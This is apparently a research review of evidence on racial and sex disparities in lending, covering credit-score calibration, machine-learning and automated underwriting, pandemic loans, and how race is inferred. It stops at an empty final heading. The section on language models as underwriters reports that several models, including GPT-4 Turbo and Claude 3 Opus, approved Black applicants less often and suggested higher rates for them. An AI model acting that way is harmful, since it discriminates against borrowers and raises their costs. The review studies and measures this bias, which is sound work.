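P₀ is the amount of the loan, f(t) is the chance of default in month t, Pₜ is the amount the borrower would still owe then, and Rₜ is what the lender would recover. For example, a $10,000 loan might have a 6% chance of default when the borrower owes $7,000 and a 4% chance when the borrower owes $4,000. If the lender would recover nothing, its expected loss is $580, or 5.8% of the loan.

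The platform's target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, and so were its actual losses on their loans. A preference for safer borrowers should therefore have made these loans more profitable, so it doesn't explain their lower returns.

The platform could also earn less on loans to Black applicants and men if those applicants accepted only unusually good offers. Coots and colleagues tested this with a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and the differences between groups remained.

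That estimate requires a lot of extrapolation, because only about 15% of approved applicants accepted an offer. The acceptance rates are more direct evidence. Black applicants accepted 16.4% of the time and White applicants 13.4%, so Black applicants do not appear to have been choosier. Men accepted less often than women (13.8% against 15.4%), so shopping around is harder to rule out as part of the explanation for the difference by sex.

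A lender might also charge more to people who seem willing to pay more, but Coots and colleagues don't treat this as an innocent explanation. Courts have held that only creditworthiness can justify unequal loan terms, so such a markup could amount to disparate impact if it fell more heavily on women.

### Rebuilding the lender's model

The remaining explanation is that the platform misjudged risk. It would not share its risk estimates, so Coots and colleagues trained boosted trees on the same variables, without race or sex. The rebuilt model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but significantly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It was accurate for men and slightly overestimated the risk for women.

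The platform's own model may have differed, but its interest rates are indirect evidence of its risk estimates, since rates should rise with estimated risk. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The platform's model therefore probably made the same errors.

This result extends Bakker and colleagues' finding. Their model was simple and used credit-file data. The platform's data included non-traditional information, and the rebuilt model was flexible, yet the miscalibration remained. So a lender can't count on a flexible model and more data to remove it.

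Coots and colleagues then gave the model the inferred race and sex of each borrower. The AUC, which measures only ranking, barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.667, but the new model was calibrated for every group. The table shows the estimated effect of using this model to make loans.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
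| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

The approval gap between Black and White applicants would widen by about 4 percentage points, and the price gap would roughly double. The extra interest on a typical loan to a Black borrower would be about $70 in the first year. Using race or sex in this way is disparate treatment, and Coots and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration.

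To explain why race would predict default among people whose files look the same, Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a bad month. This fits the survey by Bakker and colleagues, but Coots and colleagues say it is only one of many possibilities.

### Reliable borrowers still get lower scores

The same data show a disadvantage for Black borrowers when people are compared by repayment instead of by score. Among people who did not default between 2016 and 2020, the average score at the start of the period was 735 for White people, 699 for Hispanic people and 660 for Black people. Within this group, people from low-income families scored 41 points lower than those from high-income families.

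The score is therefore neither calibrated nor balanced. Raising every Black borrower's score would improve its balance but worsen its calibration.

This helps to reconcile the racial findings with those of Albanesi and Vamossy, whose evidence comes largely from people who repaid. A score can rank reliable borrowers in minority areas too low and still understate the average risk of minority borrowers. The findings on income are harder to reconcile. Albanesi and Vamossy's results suggest that the score ranks low-income people too low as a group, whereas Bakker and colleagues find that it overstates the reliability of people from poor families. But the first study uses borrowers' own estimated income and the second uses their parents' income, so the two groups are not the same.

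In a 2025 summary, Bakker and colleagues also say that Black, Hispanic and low-income borrowers tend to get lower scores even with perfect repayment histories. The evidence for this is weaker. Among people with no late payment on record from 1997 to 2020, the gap between Black and White people is 16 points, and there is no gap between Hispanic and White people. The average White score in this group is only 551, lower than the average for White people who did default. The group probably includes many people with nearly empty files, so it is weak evidence about established borrowers who always pay on time.

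### Noise can look like bias

The miscalibration could also come from noise alone, as in the simulations in *How Costly is Noise?*, provided that the groups' true risks differ.

Suppose true creditworthiness, where higher numbers mean safer borrowers, averages 0 in group A and −1 in group B, with a variance of 1 in each group. The score equals true creditworthiness plus random noise, also with a variance of 1, so it is right on average for every borrower. If one borrower from each group scores 0, the best estimate of each borrower's true creditworthiness is halfway between the score and the group's average, which is 0 for the borrower from group A and −0.5 for the borrower from group B. The estimates differ because a score of 0 is average in group A but above average in group B, where more of the people who get it have scores that noise pushed above their true creditworthiness.

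If group B's scores are noisier, with a standard deviation of 2.2, the estimate for the second person falls to −0.83. Blattner and Nelson found that scores are noisier for minority applicants by about that ratio, so they expect some miscalibration even from a score that isn't biased toward either group.

For a lender that sees only the score, borrowers from group B with a score of 0 are still riskier on average. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is noise, a penalty for the whole group would make the average price right but overcharge its most reliable members. Better information about each person would bring the groups' default rates at each score closer together and raise the scores of people who repay.

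The two explanations imply different default rates among people with very low scores. If scores are noisier for one group, a very low score should be weaker evidence of high risk in that group. With the numbers above, borrowers from group B would be safer at scores below about −2.5. Bakker and colleagues found instead that Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at every score, so a difference in noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Noise together with different average risks could still produce much of the pattern.

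Mortgage lending may be an exception. According to Bakker and colleagues, Blattner and Nelson found no evidence of this miscalibration among mortgage applicants in a 2024 version of their paper, perhaps because lenders' other information corrects some of the score's errors. But Bakker and colleagues also cite earlier studies by Bhutta and Canner (2013) and by Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2016), in which Black mortgage borrowers fell behind on payments more often than White borrowers with similar scores.

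### Exclusion as a cause of default

Higher default rates among Black borrowers could also result from how lenders have treated them. Someone who is refused a cheap loan in an emergency may turn to a payday lender, pay far more and then miss other bills. The resulting default goes into the credit file and seems to confirm that the first lender was right to refuse.

Some evidence supports this. Bakker and colleagues cite Brown, Cookson and Heimer (2019), who found that people who grew up near financial institutions on Native American reservations defaulted less as adults. In the survey of young adults, use of payday loans, pawnshops and similar services accounted for more than half of the gaps in missed payments by race and background. But people often turn to those services because they are already in financial trouble, so the survey can't show which came first.

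Bakker and colleagues doubt that unfair loan terms explain most of the gap. The gap appears when people are in their early twenties, before most have large debts, and it is largely in paying phone and utility bills, which cost the same whatever the customer's race or score. Low scores also can't directly explain why two people who both score 650 go on to repay differently. Unequal treatment of people with the same score might explain it, and they cite many studies that find racial gaps in lending, especially where loan officers have discretion.

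The effects of exclusion may also outlast any one person's credit history. If children learn how to deal with banks and bills from the adults around them, a community that lenders avoided for decades could pass the effects on to its children. Bakker and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, a 19th-century bank for formerly enslaved people.

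### Loans that were never made

A test that compares profits covers only the loans a lender has made. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses some minority applicants at random and charges the rest a fair price. Its returns would be the same for every group, so it would pass the test despite blatant discrimination. The audit therefore supports a conclusion about the platform's prices but not about its approvals.

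Another reason for caution is that three-year loans from 2019 ran through the pandemic, when job losses and relief payments may have affected groups differently. A model that was well calibrated on earlier loans could still have looked miscalibrated by 2022. The rebuilt model doesn't rule this out, because Coots and colleagues trained and tested it on the same loans.

The differences are probably larger than they appear, because BISG, the method used to estimate race, puts some borrowers in the wrong group. About 15% of borrowers had no race estimate.

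Coots and colleagues expect similar results at other lenders. They cite one study in which business credit scores underestimated the risk of minority owners and another in which consumer scores overestimated the risk of women with subprime credit. But the direction may not be the same everywhere. Bakker and colleagues report that Dobbie and colleagues (2021) found lending bias against immigrants and older people in the United Kingdom.

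## Automated lending compared with human loan officers

Most of the studies so far compare one statistical model with another, or a score with what borrowers later repaid. Some researchers compare automated lending with human judgment, because software often replaces a loan officer. A new model that leaves a wider gap between borrower groups than a scorecard would may still leave a narrower one than a prejudiced officer would.

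Automation and flexible prediction are different changes, though lenders sometimes make them together. A lender automates when software takes over work that staff used to do, even if the software only checks a payslip or applies a fixed rule. Flexible prediction is a way of estimating default risk, and a lender can use it while leaving the final decision to a person. Evidence about one is therefore not enough to judge the other.

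### Pandemic loans with no risk to the lender

The clearest evidence that automation can reduce a racial gap comes from software that didn't predict default. In March 2020 the US government set up the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses through the pandemic. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the program because lenders had no credit risk to weigh. The government guaranteed every loan in full, set the interest rate at 1% and fixed the amount at two and a half times a firm's monthly payroll. But private lenders decided which firms to serve, and many had far more applications than they could handle.

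Howell and colleagues inferred owners' race from names and locations for 4.2 million loans. Fintech lenders, which operate online and automate most of the process, made 17.4% of these loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech lenders' loans, compared with 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% of those from small banks.

Those shares could simply reflect where Black owners applied. Some smaller banks provide a better test because they handed their loan processing to a software company partway through the program. Before the change, 4.4% of their loans went to Black-owned firms. Afterward the share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that hadn't automated.

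Part of the increase in automated banks' lending to Black-owned firms comes from loan size and location rather than prejudice. The government paid lenders a fee of 5% on loans up to $350,000, so a bank earned $500 for a $10,000 loan and $15,000 for a $300,000 loan. A bank that processed applications by hand had good reason to put the small ones last, and Black-owned firms tended to need small loans. Automated lenders could handle small loans cheaply and serve places without bank branches. When Howell and colleagues compared loans of similar size to similar firms in similar places, the effect of automation on the banks' lending to Black-owned firms fell from 6 points to 4.3.

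Researchers tested whether banks treated applicants unequally using about 280,000 applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one to a bank or fintech lender roughly at random. At fintech lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely as other firms to get a loan. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan at all. Automation also made a bigger difference in areas with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by racist Google searches and tests of racial attitudes. Differences in firms' revenue, cash flow or rates of fraud did not explain the pattern.

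The study is strong evidence that staff at some banks put Black-owned firms at a disadvantage and that software removed part of that disadvantage. The absence of credit risk makes the study convincing but also limits it. Lenders had no need to predict who would repay, so the program couldn't reproduce the gaps that arise from credit files.

### How much of the mortgage gap depends on lenders' decisions

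Ordinary mortgage lenders use both a model that predicts default and human judgment to assess applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, tried to separate the two using confidential federal data on applications from 2018 and 2019. The 2024 working-paper version covers nearly 9 million applications.

For each application, the data include the credit score and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to many borrowers with small down payments or low scores, each provide one. These systems predict default from facts such as credit history, debts, savings and down payment, and check that the loan meets the program's rules. They are not allowed to use race or neighborhood. Fannie Mae does not publish its algorithm, so outsiders can't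 tell how flexible the model is.

The lender's underwriter makes the final decision and does not have to follow the recommendation. Many lenders also set stricter standards of their own. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often lenders refused minority applicants than White applicants.

| Adjustment | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
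| Recommendation, credit score, debts, down payment, lender and other factors | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The system's recommendations account for about half of the Black–White gap in refusals. The gaps in refusals and in negative recommendations are both about 9 percentage points, so the recommendations would account for nearly all of the refusal gap if lenders always followed them. But lenders approve some applicants whom the system rejects and refuse some whom it accepts. If a negative recommendation raises the chance of refusal by about 50 points instead of 100, a 9-point gap in recommendations produces a gap of about 4.5 points in refusals.

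The last row shows the most that unequal treatment of otherwise similar applicants seems to add, which is 2 points for Black applicants, 1 for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants. Munnell and colleagues (1996) found about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline to better compliance with fair-lending law. Automated underwriting also spread during those years, and comparing the two periods can't show which mattered more.

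### Whether the last two points are bias

Lenders see more than the researchers do, such as an applicant's cash reserves or time in a job, so the remaining gap could reflect risk that is missing from the data. There is good evidence that such risk explains part of the gap for Black applicants. The automated systems don't use race, yet they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black applicant than a White applicant who looked the same in the data. They must have used information the researchers couldn't see. For Hispanic and Asian applicants the difference was close to zero, so this test gives no evidence that missing risk explains the gaps they face.

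Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the most lenient had almost none. The correlation between strictness and the gap was 0.63 for Black applicants. Strict lenders could produce this pattern by requiring something of everyone that fewer minority applicants had, such as larger savings, or by demanding more paperwork and giving minority applicants less help with it. Lenders often gave incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify as the reason for the unexplained refusals, and in a survey minority borrowers reported poorer service.

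If prejudiced staff caused the remaining gap, it should be smaller at fintech lenders, but it was no smaller there and may have been larger. This is weaker evidence against staff prejudice than it seems. Every application in the main sample had already gone through an automated system, so the test only compares lenders that differ in how much people do afterward.

Some researchers think discretion matters more than this. Giacoletti and colleagues (2023), whom Bhutta and colleagues cite, found a Black–White refusal gap of 7 points and attributed at least half of it to unequal treatment, which they inferred from racial differences in when loans closed within each month. The 7-point gap is hard to compare with the figures above because they did not adjust for credit scores, but their argument depends on the timing of loans, not the total gap.

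### Gaps that remain without a loan officer

The mortgage data also support an objection to the whole comparison, because a lender that followed the automated recommendations exactly would still refuse Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants. It would refuse fewer people in every group, since lenders are stricter than the systems, but the gap would hardly change.

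Approval gaps can persist under automated lending because applicants' financial data differ by group. Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average than White applicants, and more debt relative to their incomes and home values. Some of these differences may come from earlier discrimination, for example by employers, which removing a biased loan officer can't correct. A better default model may not correct it either. The random forest tested by Fuster and colleagues narrowed the simulated Black–White approval gap by less than a percentage point.

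Human discretion can help applicants. An underwriter may overlook a blemish if the applicant has a good explanation, and in Blattner and Nelson's simulation, lenders that relied on the credit score alone wrongly refused more minority applicants. But lenders don't seem to extend this leniency equally. Bhutta and colleagues found that among similar applicants whom the automated system had rejected, lenders were more likely to approve the White ones.

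Lenders' own extra standards affect minority applicants more, even when a lender applies them to everyone, and they are harder to justify when the government bears most of the credit risk. Stricter lenders had fewer late payments on their government-backed loans, so the standards appear to screen out some real risk. Bhutta and colleagues focus on disparate treatment and do not address whether the standards screen out enough risk to justify the refusals, which is a question of disparate impact.

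### Prices on guaranteed loans

Automation may affect borrowing costs differently from approvals. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses data from Hurtado and Sakong (2024), found that automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in access to mortgages but slightly larger gaps in cost, though the cost gaps were close to zero overall. The access gaps appeared even among customers of the same loan officer, so they don't arise only because minority applicants end up with harsher officers.

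Price gaps are hard to interpret when lenders bear the risk of default, because a higher rate may reflect a higher risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided most of this problem by studying mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The guarantor takes on the credit risk in return for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Suppose two borrowers have the same score and the same down payment, and their lender owes the same fee on both loans. If one pays 4.1% and the other 4.0%, the extra 0.1 points can't be compensation for a higher default risk, because the fee already covers that risk.

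Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers of equivalent risk, both on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and on loans insured by the FHA. They estimated the total cost at over $450 million a year. Fintech lenders' gaps were no smaller than other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but they were smaller on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

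The gaps were largest in neighborhoods with a high share of minority residents. One explanation is that lenders charge more where they face little competition or where borrowers compare fewer offers. A pricing program can do this as well as a loan officer, even without data on race, if it uses location or how likely a customer is to shop around. If that explanation is right, replacing loan officers with software would do little to reduce the gaps. Bartlett and colleagues treat such a markup as discrimination even if nobody intended it.

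Guaranteed loans can still differ in value to a lender. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can make a lender buy back a loan that broke the rules, and a loan earns less if the borrower refinances early.

A more serious objection concerns discount points, fees a borrower can pay upfront for a lower rate. On a $200,000 mortgage, a lender might offer 4.25% with no upfront payment or 4.0% for $2,000. If White borrowers more often have the $2,000 to spare, they will get lower rates on average even when everyone is offered the same options. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that minority borrowers had higher interest rates, but that differences in discount points offset the higher rates and total fees did not differ by race.

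*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) cites a study by Popick (2022) that modeled interest rates and discount points together and still found price gaps in 2020. In their own data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Even gaps this small can add up to a large total across the market.

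Bartlett and colleagues also estimated gaps in refusal rates of 7 to 10 percentage points. As Bhutta and colleagues point out, these estimates don't adjust for credit scores and other key facts that lenders consider, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from lenders' judgment.

### Language models as underwriters

Mortgage underwriting systems exclude race by design, but the output of a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can depend on anything in an application, including the applicant's name. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested how such models treat otherwise identical mortgage applicants of different races. They don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for underwriting, but they chose underwriting as a demanding test because the law on lending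 discrimination is so explicit.

In one study, researchers took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, pairing each label for the applicant's race (Black or White) with each of three credit scores (640, 715 or 790). They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer. Because each application appeared with both labels, the average difference between the paired answers measures the effect of the label alone.

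The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was Black, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant would have needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a White applicant. The gaps were wider for weaker applications, reaching 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.47 in interest rates at a credit score of 654. That rate difference would add about $35,000 in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

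The next table shows how the gaps changed when Bowen and colleagues varied the instructions or replaced the label with an indirect clue, either a name or a city. More than 80% of people in an earlier survey had identified each name as Black or White. The cities had the highest or lowest Black share of the population in their state.

| Information about race and instructions | Approval gap (points) | Interest-rate gap (points) |
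|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Race stated, told to "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 |
| Race stated, told to obey fair-lending law | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |
| Name only | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City only | None detected | 0.06 |

The short instruction worked better than the legal one, but neither closed the price gap. Bowen and colleagues tried these instructions only on applications that stated the applicant's race. A lender could delete that line, so names and addresses are the more realistic problem, and the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction would help with them. It does illustrate one advantage of software over a loan officer, which is that a lender can change only the stated race in thousands of applications and compare the results. Nobody can ask an officer to judge the same person twice with a different race.

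Bowen and colleagues tested whether the model had a commercial reason to charge Black borrowers more by giving it 1,000 real loans from 2022 with the borrowers' actual credit scores (results in a 2026 presentation by Bowen, Price and colleagues under the same title). When the prompt left out race, the model's rates showed no clear racial gap after adjustment for credit score, debts and down payment. When the prompt included race, Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 percentage points higher than those of similar White borrowers. Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points on a delinquency rate of about 10%. The results therefore don't support the markup, but they don't rule out a difference in risk.

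Bowen and colleagues repeated the main experiment on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that were available in April 2024. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval results varied. Meta's two models approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the Black applicants, compared with nearly all of the White ones. Among those usable answers, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. Greater capability didn't reliably reduce the approval gap, which was wider for Opus than for Anthropic's smaller, less capable Claude 3 Sonnet. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently.

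## Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their comparisons. The table lists the choices behind the main results, all but one of which are American.

| Study | Old model | New model | Borrowers observed | Source for group | Gap measured | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | Logistic scorecard | Random forest | Approved mortgages | Recorded race | Approval; price | Slightly narrower; wider |
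| *How Costly is Noise?* | Commercial score; logistic | Boosted trees | Mortgage applicants | Names and addresses | Accuracy | Little change |
| Albanesi and Vamossy | Commercial score | Boosted trees and neural network | People with credit files | ZIP code | Rank; accuracy | Narrower |
| Vamossy | Logistic | Neural network | People with credit files | ZIP code and age | Approval | Wider |
| Southern European lender | Logistic | Neural network | Loan applicants | Surnames and postcodes | Approval | Wider |
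| Bakker and colleagues | Commercial score | None | People with credit files | Census forms | Default at equal scores | Score understates Black default |
| Coots and colleagues | Race-blind model | Same model plus race and sex | Online personal loans | Names and addresses | Approval; price | Wider |
| Howell and colleagues | Bank staff | Automated processing | Pandemic business loans | Names and locations | Share of loans | Narrower |
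| Bhutta and colleagues | Human underwriter | Automated recommendation | Mortgage applicants | Recorded race | Refusal | About the same |

No two studies made the same set of choices, so two results can differ without contradicting each other.

### What the new model replaces

Suppose the approval gap between two groups is 20 percentage points when loan officers decide, 14 with a logistic scorecard and 16 with a flexible model. The flexible model narrows the gap compared with the officers but widens it compared with the scorecard, so two studies that use different baselines can correctly report opposite effects.

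The choice of baseline can matter a lot even within a single paper. In Blattner and Nelson's study, boosted trees cut the AUC gap between non-minority and minority applicants by 15% relative to VantageScore but by only 4% relative to the logistic model. Even the 4% reduction isn't purely an effect of flexibility, because the trees also used many more variables.

Albanesi and Vamossy's study also differs from Vamossy's earlier dissertation in its baseline. In the dissertation, a logistic model achieved nearly all of the neural network's gain over the commercial score for reliable young borrowers, and the network widened the approval gap compared with the logistic model.

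A commercial score has to work for card issuers, car lenders and mortgage banks, and its designers fitted it to data on other borrowers from other years. Comparing a new model with it helps a credit union that buys scores and is thinking of building its own model. A bank that already builds scorecards needs a comparison with a logistic model, which is also the only comparison that isolates the effect of the new model's flexibility. The gains that Albanesi and Vamossy report are therefore better evidence for replacing an old general-purpose score than for machine learning itself.

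Studies that compare software with human decisions also differ in the task involved. The staff whom software replaced in Howell and colleagues' study had no credit risk to judge, whereas the mortgage systems in Bhutta and colleagues' study predicted default.

Bakker and colleagues used no rival model at all, so their results can't show whether a flexible model would correct the score's errors.

### Whose repayment researchers can see

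A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, so the label a model learns from (repaid or defaulted) exists only for people whom an earlier decision-maker approved. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B all have a score of 600. Sixty applicants in group A have savings, and 20 in group B do. Applicants with savings default 10% of the time, and those without savings default 40% of the time. A loan officer asks applicants about their savings, lends only to those who have some, and doesn't record the answers.

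If everyone got a loan, 22% of group A and 34% of group B would default. The lender's records show a 10% default rate for both groups because the loan officer lent only to people with savings. A model trained on those records predicts 10% for anyone with a score of 600, and it looks perfectly calibrated when a researcher tests it on the same records. The error appears only when the model replaces the officer and the lender starts lending to people without savings.

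Selection can also exaggerate a difference. If the officer had lent to everyone in group B but only to savers in group A, the records would show default rates of 34% for group B and 10% for group A, twice the true difference.

Studies of borrowers also miss many people with the lowest scores. Bakker and colleagues found a 98-point gap between the average scores of White and Black Americans in 2020. They cite gaps of only 41 points among mortgage applicants in Bhutta and colleagues' data and 13 points among FHA home buyers in Bhutta and Hizmo's. Those two figures use FICO scores, so the comparison is rough, but the gap also shrank when Bakker and colleagues limited their own data to people with mortgages.

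Researchers have several ways to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, each with its own limitation. Blattner and Nelson look at how refused applicants repaid their other debts, which leaves out the 9% who had none. That group probably includes many of the applicants with the least credit history, who are the ones in dispute.

Another method uses people who apply to more than one lender. *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to find such people among 207 million mortgage applications. If one lender refuses an applicant and another accepts them, the applicant still has a repayment record. But people whom every lender refuses have none, and they are likely to be riskier.

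A third method relies on cases being assigned to decision-makers by chance. Courts face the same problem with bail, because nobody can see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. To get around this, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* compares New York City judges who got similar cases but released different shares of defendants. In a lending version, suppose loan officers receive applicants at random. Those who approve 60% see 5% of their borrowers default, those who approve 80% see 7%, and those who approve 90% see 8%. Extending the line to 100% gives a default rate of 9% for all applicants, including those who were refused.

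With this approach, the bail study found that an algorithm without data on race recommended release 8 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Lenders rarely receive applicants at random, although the online marketplace in Howell and colleagues' study came close. The extrapolation also becomes less reliable the larger the share of applicants the most lenient officer rejects.

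Loan records show which lender a firm used, but not which eligible firms went without a loan. Researchers can sometimes identify those firms from other data. *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program* (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2022) uses state licenses to list 9,980 Florida restaurants, nearly all of which were eligible for a pandemic loan. Black-owned restaurants were 34 percentage points less likely than White-owned ones to get a loan from a bank and 25 points less likely to get one at all. Adjusting for location and restaurant characteristics reduced these gaps to 17 and 10 points. Online lenders therefore made up for only part of the gap in bank lending. Loan records alone would show that a high share of online lenders' loans went to Black-owned restaurants, but not the gap that remained.

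### Which gap they measure

Changing the model can narrow one gap while widening another. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. Everyone in group A has a 10% risk of default. In group B, half have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, but the old model predicts 20% for all of them. The new model predicts each person's risk correctly. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25% and charges everyone else a break-even rate. It borrows at 5% and recovers nothing from defaulters.

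| Measure | Group A: old → new | Group B: old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100% → 100% | 100% → 50% |
| Average interest rate | 16.7% → 16.7% | 31.3% → 10.5% |
| AUC within the group | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| Average percentile of those who repay (100 = safest) | 75 → 50 | 25 → 57 |

The new model is much worse for group B when measured by approvals, but much better when measured by price, accuracy or rank. The safer half of the group pays a third of the old rate, while the 50 people in the riskier half get no loan, even though about 32 of them would have repaid. A study that reported only one row of the table would be accurate but misleading.

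The wider price gap that Fuster and colleagues found in mortgages is compatible with the higher ranks that Albanesi and Vamossy found for reliable low-income borrowers. To show that the studies conflict, researchers would have to calculate both measures on each study's data.

Elzayn and colleagues applied six definitions of fairness to the same American mortgage market and reached very different conclusions. Lenders refuse Black applicants more often, which looks harsh if fairness means equal refusal rates. If it means equal default rates, lenders look lenient toward Black borrowers, 8.3% of whom defaulted within two years of getting a mortgage, compared with 2.3% of White borrowers. Other definitions compare refusal rates among creditworthy applicants, or the standards that lenders applied to borrowers who barely qualified.

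Researchers also have to decide which differences between applicants to adjust for. In *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) examined ten large mortgage lenders. Adjusting for debts, income and other facts generally shrank the Black–White difference in refusals, but by amounts that varied widely between lenders. Even with these adjustments, the public data explained at most 56% of the variation in any lender's decisions. The three work for a consultancy, Cornerstone Research, and advise litigators to review individual loan files as well. In August 2025 a federal court refused to let applicants sue Wells Fargo as a class, because they relied on a difference in refusal rates and had no class-wide evidence that the bank had caused it.

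Coots and colleagues point out that adjusting for every input to a race-blind algorithm hides any gap the algorithm produces, so more adjustment isn't always better.

### How they know a borrower's race

Using data from 2014 to 2016, VantageScore reported in 2022 that its 4.0 score had no racial bias. The company matched credit records to the racial makeup of ZIP codes and found that people with the same score defaulted at nearly the same rate whatever the makeup of their area. Bakker and colleagues repeated this method on their own data and traced the company's result mainly to the use of ZIP codes instead of each person's race.

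A short calculation shows how ZIP codes can hide a gap. At a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people default, a difference of 14 points. Suppose a researcher labels everyone in areas that are 70% Black as Black, and everyone in areas that are 10% Black as White, and that all the other residents are White. The measured default rates are

0.7 × 61% + 0.3 × 47% = 56.8%

0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 47% = 48.4%

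The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the areas' Black shares. Here that difference is 0.6, so a true gap of 14 points shrinks to a measured gap of 8.4.

The calculation assumes that the areas differ only in their racial makeup, so that each group's default rate at this score is the same in both. That is unlikely to hold exactly, because other factors, such as where people grew up, also predict default among those with equal scores. If everyone in the mostly Black areas had a default rate 5 points higher, the measured gap would be 13.4 points, close to the true gap by coincidence. The mix of races within areas can't remove a gap by itself unless the areas have almost the same makeup, so something else about the areas or the data probably contributed to VantageScore's result.

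Adding surnames to addresses, as BISG does, reduces the error in inferring race but doesn't eliminate it. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated racial gaps in small-business loan approvals more for traditional lenders than for fintech lenders, so comparisons based on BISG could understate fintech lenders' advantage. Even infrequent misclassification can matter. In a study of foster care, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, investigators recorded the wrong race for 8% to 9% of Black and White children, which hid about 24% of the racial disparity in placements.

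Chernenko and Scharfstein explain that errors in inferred race can also distort other findings. If an algorithm identifies Black owners more accurately in counties with more racial prejudice, the measured lending gap will be larger in those counties even if lenders behave the same way everywhere. This could have explained why Howell and colleagues found that automation mattered more in prejudiced areas. But Chernenko and Scharfstein used self-reported race from Florida's voter rolls and also found that Black-owned restaurants were less likely to get bank loans in more prejudiced counties. Errors in inferred race are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

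Inferring borrowers' race can make gaps look smaller, but it can also exaggerate or reverse them. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) tested how well seven methods measured gaps in how often each group borrowed from fintech lenders, using 267,212 pandemic loans whose borrowers had reported their own race. One method, which adds first names to BISG, overstated the Hispanic–White gap by more than 40%. BISG got the direction of the Hispanic–Asian gap wrong. The method that used only ZIP codes ranked sixth of the seven on the Black–White gap. The method that classified individuals most accurately was often not the one that measured gaps best.

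A correction to BISG by Imai and co-authors (2023) gave the most accurate estimates of the Black–White gap. It assumes that a surname carries no information about the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. The correction did worse for Asian Americans, for whom this assumption seems to fail because surnames also reflect country of origin.

Albanesi and Vamossy found gains for reliable borrowers in minority areas but small relative losses for Black and Hispanic mortgage holders whose race was recorded. Racial mixing within ZIP codes doesn't explain this difference, because mixing alone can shrink a gain but can't turn a loss into a gain. Either something else about minority areas produced the gain, or mortgage holders differ from other borrowers. Labeling the same mortgage holders by ZIP code would show which explanation is right.

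### What remains in dispute

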